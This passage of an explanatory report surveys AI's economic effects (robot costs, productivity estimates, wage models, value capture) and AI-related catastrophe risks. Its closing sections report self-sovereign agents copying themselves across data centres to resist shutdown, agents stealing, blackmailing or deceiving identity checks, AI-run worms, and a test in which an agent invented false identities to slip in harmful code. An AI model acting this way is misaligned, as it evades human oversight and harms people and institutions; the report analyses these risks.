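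| Cost per hour | $15,000 robot | $250,000 robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase and upkeep | $1.10 | $18.80 |
| Electricity and computing | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Supervision | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Total | $9.70 | $27.40 |
| Total for the same output at half a person's speed | $19.40 | $54.80 |

With these assumptions, the cheap robot saves money if it works at more than about a third of a person's speed, and the expensive one if it works at more than about nine-tenths. Supervision makes up most of the cheap robot's cost. If each robot needed its own supervisor, the total would be over $32 an hour, and it would be cheaper to have the supervisor do the job. Reducing failures, and so the need for supervision, would therefore save far more than cheaper hardware.

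The cost is very different if a large language model controls the robot. Playground puts the hardest tasks at about $115 and 30 minutes per completed task, or $230 an hour for the model alone. In its optimistic projection, a completed task would cost $12 and take three minutes within a year, but only because the model would fail less often; the hourly cost would stay about the same. A worker paid $30 an hour earns $12 in 24 minutes, so the robot would be cheaper only for tasks that take a person longer than that. Cheaper computing would lower the cost, as would using the large model to plan and a small one to control movement.

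*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Sceptics note that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small model in case it lost its internet connection.

### Could AI speed up the production of robots?

All these estimates assume that people keep designing and building robots at roughly the present pace. General AI might change that by designing motors and hands, writing control software and testing both in simulation. Williams expects roboticists to use models like Astra to create simulated environments and training data, even if the models never control robots directly. Better software would also improve the robots already in use.

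Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would first raise output by directing human workers, and that robots could later build more robots, with fully automated factories doubling their number about once a year. If there were 100,000 robots able to do most physical jobs, ten doublings would bring the total to about 100 million, roughly the number of Americans whose jobs can't be done from home. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year and 20 if it doubled every two years.

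The most obvious objection to a rapid takeover of physical work is that factories take time to build. AI can design a plant in a day, but builders still have to pour the foundations and install the machines, each of which has its own suppliers. Robot production can drive its own growth only when robots can do nearly all of this work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, the number of available people would limit growth. Robots can't yet load a dishwasher, so they are some way from being able to assemble a gearbox factory. Davidson and Hadshar reply that AI could direct people who lack the necessary skills, which would let construction speed up before robots are ready.

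A shortage of raw materials is a weaker objection, at least at first. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year. If each weighs 1.5 tonnes and a humanoid robot weighs 70 kilograms, 1% of that material would be enough, by weight, for about 19 million robots. Specialised parts are scarcer. Motors need magnets made from rare-earth metals. China dominates the supply of these metals, and a new mine usually takes many years to open. AI might find substitutes, but someone would still have to produce them in quantity.

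Governments could slow the adoption of robots further. In the summer of 2026, the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, although China makes many of the robot bodies that Western software might run on, as noted in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Such a ban raises prices and delays adoption in the short run. But a government that fears falling behind in robots has reason to relax its own rules, just as one that fears falling behind in AI does. It can do so most easily for factories, where robots work away from the public. Robots that care for patients or drive among pedestrians would probably still have to win approval one place at a time, as Waymo has.

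## Which work would people still do if AI could do every task?

Parts shortages and permit requirements could delay robots for years, but neither puts physical work permanently beyond AI's reach. Economists have modelled what happens to output and wages as AI takes over more tasks, and in some models all of them. Their results range from a barely noticeable rise in productivity to an economy that grows 18% a year while wages collapse. The differences depend mostly on whether there are still necessary tasks that only people can do, and on how scarce computing power is.

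### Small savings on a few tasks

The best-known cautious estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The result is the rise in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu reached 4.6% by taking about 20% of the economy as exposed to AI, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and assuming that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that.

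The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of the economy raises total output by the saving times that part's share of the economy. This works well for small improvements, but it leaves out new products and faster science, and it can't describe an economy in which AI does most of the work.

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, kept Acemoglu's method but changed some of the inputs. Arnon used the same ratings but counted 40% of the economy as exposed, by including tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, which Acemoglu had left out. Arnon also expected the saving on labour costs to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Both Acemoglu and Arnon used the figure of 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision and is weak evidence about language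 models.

The time saved per task matters even more. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) found that Claude sped up tasks by about 80%, enough to raise annual growth in American labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points, or almost 20% over ten years. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the whole gap between Anthropic's result and Acemoglu's to the time saved per task. But Claude estimated how long the tasks would have taken without help, and people tend to bring it the tasks it does well. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic later cut its figure to about 1.0 point a year to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong.

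Acemoglu was still sceptical in June 2026. He argues that automation raises productivity only if machines do a task much better or more cheaply than people, so the cost of fitting AI into a business can cancel out a small improvement (Fortune, 2026).

American labour productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to a calculation by Erik Brynjolfsson reported in Fortune (2026). The extra 1.3 points are about twice the gain Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years, but nobody has shown how much of the increase AI caused. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI in the national figures. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* casts doubt on this because only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day.

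### Why the slowest work holds back the rest

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that playing a Beethoven string quartet took as many musicians and as much time as it had in Beethoven's day, while factory workers produced more every year. Musicians' pay rose anyway, because otherwise fewer people would have become musicians, so concerts became more expensive compared with factory goods. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which work that machines can't speed up tends to take a growing share of spending.

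*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's idea to AI. If some necessary tasks are hard to automate, they limit total output however fast the other tasks become. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. If σ is 0, a restaurant with a thousand cooked meals and one waiter gains nothing from cooking more. If σ is 1 or higher, enough cooking can make up for almost any shortage of waiters. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes every task essential.

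Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy, measured by cost, unlimited and free, while the rest stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to 1/(1 − s). The arithmetic is the same as for a ten-hour job in which AI does nine hours of the work instantly. One hour remains, so the job gets done ten times as fast, and improving AI's part of the work can't make it any faster.

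| Share of the economy made unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third (about half of all paid labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use the middle row to represent automating all cognitive work. At their preferred σ of 0.3, even that would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

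Output could grow more than these figures show, because the formula assumes that people who lose their work to AI do nothing else. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the exponent would become −1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, automating a third of the economy would then multiply output by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and automating 90% would multiply it by 100 instead of ten. A former accountant can't rewire a house without training, so the short-run result is probably closer to the table's figures.

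### More output, less income

When tasks are poor substitutes, people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheaper. Suppose AI does half of the economy's work and cuts the price of that work to a hundredth of its old level, with σ at 0.5. People would buy ten times as much of it relative to everything else, so AI's work would make up 91% of output measured at the old prices. But at a hundredth of the old price, people would spend only a tenth as much on it as on everything else, which is 9% of total spending. AI could therefore produce most of the output while people doing the remaining work earned most of the income.

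Computers have followed this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a modern desk computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing, but weaker evidence about AI, which could replace workers in tasks where earlier computers only helped them.

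While some tasks remain weak links, the people who can do them are in a strong position. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Pay in these jobs would rise if demand grew faster than the number of people able to do them, but it could fall if millions of displaced office workers applied.

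### How long could bottlenecks last?

Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve. In the slower version, machines everywhere improve as they have in American private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. In the faster version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income only shows that the model has left something out, such as the supply of land or energy. If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to around 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

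The weakest part of these simulations is their estimate of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated in each decade. From its answers, they calculated that machines in private business had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

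Some critics accept the model but expect AI to remove the bottlenecks much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of the model it discusses. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth won't accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. An AI company that expects to automate every task within ten years could agree with Jones and still expect explosive growth.

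### Comparative advantage

If AI could do every task, no such bottlenecks would remain. Economists who expect people to keep working even then usually cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour either drafting contracts or handling customer complaints.

| | Contracts per hour | Complaints per hour | Contracts given up per complaint |
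| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AI might be 100 times as productive as a person at drafting contracts and 20 times as productive at handling complaints. The AI could then draft five contracts in the time it needs to handle one complaint, while a person could draft only one in the time they need. If the AI's owner pays a person the price of three contracts to handle a complaint, both gain, because the AI can draft five contracts in the time it saves and the person earns three times as much as they could by drafting.

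The same numbers also limit the person's pay. The one complaint they handle in an hour saves a twentieth of an hour of the AI's time. If that time rents for $100 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than $5 an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the limit is ten cents. Someone who needs $15 an hour to live on could earn it only if the AI's time were worth at least $300 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore means that hiring a person makes sense at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

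Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that the wage could be high, because computing power is limited and would have more valuable uses. In the example, that would mean AI time stays expensive, which is plausible while chips are scarce. But if an hour of AI time rents for $300 and costs $2 in hardware and electricity, companies have a strong incentive to build more data centres, which pushes the rent down. For physical work, the cost of a robot limits the wage. In the earlier example with a cheap robot, that cost was about $2 an hour once nobody had to supervise it.

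*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same objection with horses. After the car arrived, people still kept horses for entertainment, but far fewer. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. Unlike horses, people can own property and vote, but those rights protect their income rather than their wages.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, turns this limit into a general model. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. In the long run, nobody earns more than

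value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the person

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. AI eventually does all of it, though people may work alongside it. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at its present level without slowing growth. People might keep some of this work for good, because the computing power needed to replace them would be worth more elsewhere. But they would keep it only because they were cheaper than AI. If a hotel receptionist's wage rose above the cost of replacing them, the hotel would switch to AI.

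Since output grows with computing power and wages don't, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This could take a long time, judging by Restrepo's figures. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to eight million times as much computing power. The comparison is very rough, and AI needs far less computing than a brain for some tasks, such as arithmetic. Still, the first AI able to do every job would not immediately have enough chips to do them all.

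Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they do today, so employers outside the zone would have to pay the group at least what it could earn inside. Some individuals could still earn much less than before. For example, a surgeon who earns ten times the average because few people can operate would lose that premium once AI could operate too.

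The argument also assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. Workers in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid data centres for them. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a standard production function, output = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. Suppose AGI acts like a thousandfold increase in labour, and a is 0.65.

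| What else changes | Wages compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9% |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold, and nothing else is scarce | 100% |
| Capital also grows a thousandfold, but land receives a tenth of income | 50% |

In the bottom row, doubling the level of technology, A, would bring wages back to where they started, and AGI might well raise A by more than that. Barnett accepts that the argument is not conclusive and does not predict that people will starve, since they could have income from other sources. On the land problem, Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. That increase would help workers who own land more than those who rent.

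### When would wages fall?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the path to full automation. In their model, AI takes over tasks in order of how much computing they need, starting with the simplest. Wages depend on whether automation, which leaves fewer tasks for people, moves faster than investment, which gives workers more machines to work with.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
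| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, with growth of about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | AI can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | AI can do everything after five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then begin to recover around year nine |

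In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, but a worker's wage is no higher than the return on a machine that could do the same job.

Wages collapse before AI can do everything because there are too many people for the remaining tasks. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. At that ratio, labour stops being scarce once AI can do 82% of tasks. The other 18% don't provide enough work for everyone, so some people have to compete with machines. Since all workers in the basic model are interchangeable, that competition sets everyone's wage. If investment had raised the ratio to 19, the threshold would be 95%. Slower automation therefore helps workers by giving investment time to raise the ratio.

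Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that can't grow, such as minerals, and that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, technology improves so quickly that wages eventually rise with the rest of the economy. They don't combine the two extensions, so the model doesn't show which effect would be larger. The dates are also only illustrative, because Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation themselves.

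### Jobs where customers want a person

All these limits on wages depend on a machine being able to replace the person, given enough computing power, which it can't do if the customer is paying specifically for a human to do the work. *What remains scarce after AGI*, a 2026 interview with Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, calls such work the "relational sector". Pay in this sector could rise as society gets richer, through the Baumol effect, because AI doesn't make a human string quartet any cheaper.

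Computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch and sponsor human champions. Few chess players can live on their winnings, though, so an audience's preference for people doesn't create many jobs by itself.

In service jobs, the preference for a human worker is often weaker than one might expect. Jones and Tonetti mention lift operators, who were once everywhere but whom few passengers miss. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco cost at least 30% more on average than Uber or Lyft rides, so some passengers were paying extra to travel without a driver.

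Therapy is a harder case. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI knew them perfectly and never got tired. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues found that a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression by about half, and that users rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. This only partly supports Restrepo, because the comparison group was on a waiting list rather than seeing a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations.

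Customers may also care who did the work but be unable to tell. Porter and Machery (2024) reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* that readers did slightly worse than chance at identifying AI poems, but rated poems lower when told that AI had written them. This preference protects human poets only if buyers can trust how poems are labelled. Live performance, sport and friendship are safer because the person is part of what people value and is visibly human, at least until robots become hard to tell from people.

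A small human sector could still support good wages if the economy became large enough. Labour receives about 65% of income in the American data. If that share fell to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would be about 54% higher than today. If the share fell to 10% and the economy only doubled, total wages would be 69% lower.

### Jobs the law reserves for people

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, with enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after AI could do everything. Keeping these jobs human reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

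A law can protect a job for decades. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so its petrol stations still employ attendants, although drivers in other states fill their own. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 but ended it in 2023. These laws lasted partly because they added little or nothing to the price of petrol. A law that kept AI out of medicine would do far more harm if AI doctors were better than human ones, because patients would die as a result.

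Regulators seem to reserve a job for people mainly while they doubt that a machine can be trusted with it. California's ban on Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, covers only freeways and ends once the company shows it has fixed the cars. Judges' and lawmakers' jobs are better protected because many people think only humans should have the authority to punish them or make their laws. Even so, Korinek and Suh expect pressure for change if AI judges prove clearly fairer than human ones.

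### Jobs that carry responsibility

The law can hold a company responsible for work without requiring a person to do it, so people may not have to stay in charge just because a client can't sue an AI model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Waymo likewise carries passengers without a human driver who could be held responsible.

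Responsibility creates work when someone has to check what AI has done. On GDPval, checking took about a quarter as long as doing the task, so roughly a quarter of the hours would remain if the amount of work stayed the same. People would keep that work only if they were better than AI at finding mistakes. An AI that could do every task could also do the checking, and a person who signed the result without understanding it would take the blame for mistakes without improving the work. Some clients might still pay for that, but it would probably employ few people because one person can sign for a great deal of work.

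### Ownership

People can receive income from what they own without working. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. According to Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income in American private business had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before language models could have had much effect.

Owners also make decisions, and the law reserves some of these for people. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be human. But a director can follow an AI's advice on every vote, and even a very large company needs only about a dozen directors. For people without a job in one of the protected groups, living standards would depend on what they own or what the government pays them.

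## Who would gain economic power, and could that end in catastrophe?

If people have to live on what they own or what the government pays them, it matters who collects the income from AI. Suppose a company buys a piece of AI work that is worth $100 to it and costs $10 in chips and electricity to produce. The other $90 goes to whoever has the fewest competitors.

| Where competition is weak | Who keeps most of the $90 |
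| --- | --- |
| Only one developer has a good enough model | That developer |
| Many developers have good models, but chips are scarce | Chip makers and owners of data centres |
| AI is cheap, but few firms can sell the finished service | The firms that use AI |
| Nowhere | Consumers, through lower prices |

### Who collects the income now?

At present, chip makers are gaining most of the economic power. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated that chip and equipment makers have an average profit margin of 41% (Fortune, 2026). Apollo puts the margin for companies that make models and applications at −59%, which means they spent $159 for every $100 of revenue. The chip makers' profits therefore last only as long as their customers can increase revenue or keep raising money.

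Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, expect developers to stay in this weak position. Their customers can switch models instantly, while their suppliers are monopolists. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to the OECD, the number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks rose from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and prices fell. Most are well behind the three leaders, so a customer with a hard problem has fewer choices than the count suggests.

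Fixed costs favour large developers, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers needs $100 from each to recover the money, and one with 10 million needs $1,000. Free open-weight models limit this advantage, since nobody will pay much for work that a free model does equally well.

Scarce computing power benefits whoever owns the chips. Clark describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing will become more expensive as models improve, because the same chip will earn more. If a chip that rents for $3 an hour could do the work of an engineer paid $75 an hour, companies would bid the rent up towards $75. The rent would fall only when factories had made enough chips. Until then, a developer that rents its chips could have the best model and still pay most of the gains to the chips'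 owner.

### When does a lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, which produces data to improve the AI and profits to buy more chips. Imitation by the economy that is behind narrows the gap.

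A much simpler version has the same two outcomes. Suppose one economy starts with a 10% lead, and imitation removes 30% of the lead each year. If reinvestment adds 20% of the lead each year, the lead shrinks to about 3.5% after ten years. If reinvestment adds 40%, the lead grows to about 26% in the same time and keeps growing.

In Sytsma's simulations, recursive self-improvement was enough to make a lead permanent, but reinvested profits could do the same without it. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, so the results are evidence that permanent dominance is possible, not that it is likely.

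### From a lead to lasting control

One country growing richer would not in itself be a catastrophe, but one developer or state gaining lasting control could be. To gain that control, it would first automate AI research and improve its systems faster than rivals could copy them. It would use those systems to earn more, buy more chips and design weapons or cyberattacks that nobody else could stop. It could then keep rivals from catching up, for instance by disabling their data centres. After that, no competitor, foreign army or election could remove it.

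Whether gains in economic power from AI end in catastrophe depends most on AI research, chip making and the military. A catastrophe could happen even if AI left shops, schools and building sites untouched. A company seeking that much power would also need its own government's help or consent, since police can enter a data centre and switch it off.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any country could get far enough ahead, because China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a country with fully automated AI research could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. That depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which nobody has measured well. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that such a country could lose control of its own systems, because people would supervise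 very little of the work.

The argument that better AI would lead to military dominance looks even weaker. If AI designed a missile defence, someone would still have to build and test it. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are hard to find, and a few surviving submarines could destroy dozens of cities. The leading country would have to be almost certain that its defences worked before it could ignore that threat. Even an economic lead might not last. Researchers at RAND argue that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that AI causes.

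### Would threats of sabotage help?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects before the rival could become dominant. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres. MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

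Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this less dangerous by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, such as fully automated AI research. They also propose inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

A government can stop a project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Development is also spread over many laboratories, and spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets.

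Uncertainty of this kind makes mistaken attacks likely. Suppose a government thinks a rival's dominance would be five times as bad as the conflict a strike would start. If the strike were certain to work, the government should strike once it puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 20%. At that threshold, four out of five strikes would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state might as well ignore the threat and continue its AI programme, since the most it could lose is the programme it would give up by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles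 would be the only threat left.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine, but it is less clear that announcing the threat makes anyone safer. In the game-theory models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition less stable.

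Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurances, combined with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever a rival's AI can do. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to strike first. A country can also start building resilience alone.

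### Governments that no longer need their people

A catastrophe would not require a single winner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if many companies and countries stayed in competition and no AI ever rebelled. Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The argument then runs as follows:

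1. Firms replace workers, and later managers, because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper.
2. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits.
3. Governments automate administration, the police and the army, so fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
4. AI drafts laws and produces most news and entertainment. People still vote, but they find it harder to understand what the government is doing or to organise against it.
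5. Companies spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

People might remain comfortable as they lost influence, and GDP figures would look excellent. In a worse scenario, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities. By then, the public could no longer get leverage from strikes, taxes or the sympathy of soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

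The less a government depends on taxing people, the less revenue it loses when they leave or stop working. If it gets $85 of every $100 in revenue from people's wages and purchases, it loses $8.50 when a tenth of them strike or emigrate. If AI profits supply $90 and people only $10, it loses $1. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with those of rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Rulers of these states can pay the army and the elite without taxing the public, so they have less need to listen to it.

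Drago and Laine (2025) make the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. Economists speak of a resource curse when a country rich in oil or minerals neglects its people because its wealth doesn't depend on them. In the intelligence curse, AI takes the place of oil. They expect it to begin inside large companies with "pyramid replacement", in which firms stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss those they have, and then remove each layer of management, possibly including the executives. The recent fall in hiring of young workers fits the start of this sequence, but the same fall could occur if AI never got beyond junior work.

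The best reply to both arguments is that people in democracies can vote. If AI made a country much richer, a majority with little income would have strong reason to elect a government that shared the money. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s, and it is still a democracy with generous public services.

Norway is only a partial test, though, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could make things worse, because people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This danger is real but not inevitable. In many countries, pensioners already live largely on such payments, and politicians are afraid to cut them because pensioners vote.

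The argument also holds only if every step continues for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume AI progresses without interruption while humans lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a public revolt could interrupt either process. Voters would have the best chance of changing course while governments still needed them.

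For that reason, the order in which sectors automate may matter more than the total number of jobs lost. A country could automate most of its offices and still have soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and 700,000 police officers, little more than 1% of its workforce. Replacing them would barely change employment statistics, but it would remove one of the last checks on a government. Courts, tax offices and news organisations also employ few people and play a large part in holding governments to account.

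### Agents that pay their own way

In both scenarios, AI works for a company or a state. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in September 2026 of agents that work for nobody. In his Hyperdimensional essay *On the Loose*, he calls them "self-sovereign", a term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such an agent decides what to do, earns money, pays for its own computing power and can move between data centres.

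The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not self-sovereign, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers, where staff could have cut the power. A self-sovereign agent would have copies in several places, so cutting the power in one place would not stop it. Such an agent might escape during testing, or someone might release it deliberately. Ball has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release one. They wouldn't have to steal a model if they used an open-weight one.

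*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes how an agent that earns more than it spends could survive and pay for copies of itself. If the copies differ, those best at earning money and copying themselves become more common, even if nobody gave them that goal.

Ball regards running costs as the main natural limit on the spread of independent agents. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of their profits. An agent that costs $50 per attempt and completes 40% of its $200 projects earns an average of $80 per attempt, for a profit of $30. With a 20% success rate, it loses $10. The best model now passes about 41% of the index's projects, so an independent agent might already make a profit if it could find clients. But many agents would be bidding for the same work. If they pushed the price down to $125, an agent with a 40% success rate would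 only break even.

Crime could pay better, and Ball expects some agents to steal or to search leaked data for secrets to use for blackmail. Agents could also take over computers instead of renting them. Clark quotes research on computer worms run by AI agents, in which copies try different ways into a well-defended machine until one succeeds. The worms had no central point that a defender could shut down.

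Catastrophe would then require many such agents, with enough money and computing power to damage essential services or resist removal. Ball thinks human extinction is unlikely but considers a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

But an independent agent would have serious disadvantages. Companies can run the same model, or a better one they haven't released, and they have bank accounts, cheaper chips, and staff to deal with problems. They should nearly always outcompete the agent in honest work. Ball concedes that operating independently may not be very profitable, in which case there would be few such agents. This objection is convincing for freelance work but much less so for crime, where law-abiding companies don't compete.

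Finance and cloud computing matter most here, because an agent needs somewhere to keep its money and somewhere to run. Banks and data centres check who their customers are, but an agent could lie. Axios reports that in a security test with unusually few restrictions, one of Anthropic's agents invented false identities and tried to trick a software developer outside the test into accepting harmful code. If banks and data centres left their checks entirely to AI, a dishonest agent would only have to fool other software.

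Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would push harmless ones into crime, much as he thinks the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, linked to a person if there is one. Banks could then freeze the assets of agents that break the law, and other businesses could refuse to deal with them. This would work against an agent that needs a bank account, but not against one that runs on stolen computing power.

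The law could also make it easier for AI agents to become independent. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and run companies, while several American states introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's proposal because nobody can punish an agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

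### What could governments do?

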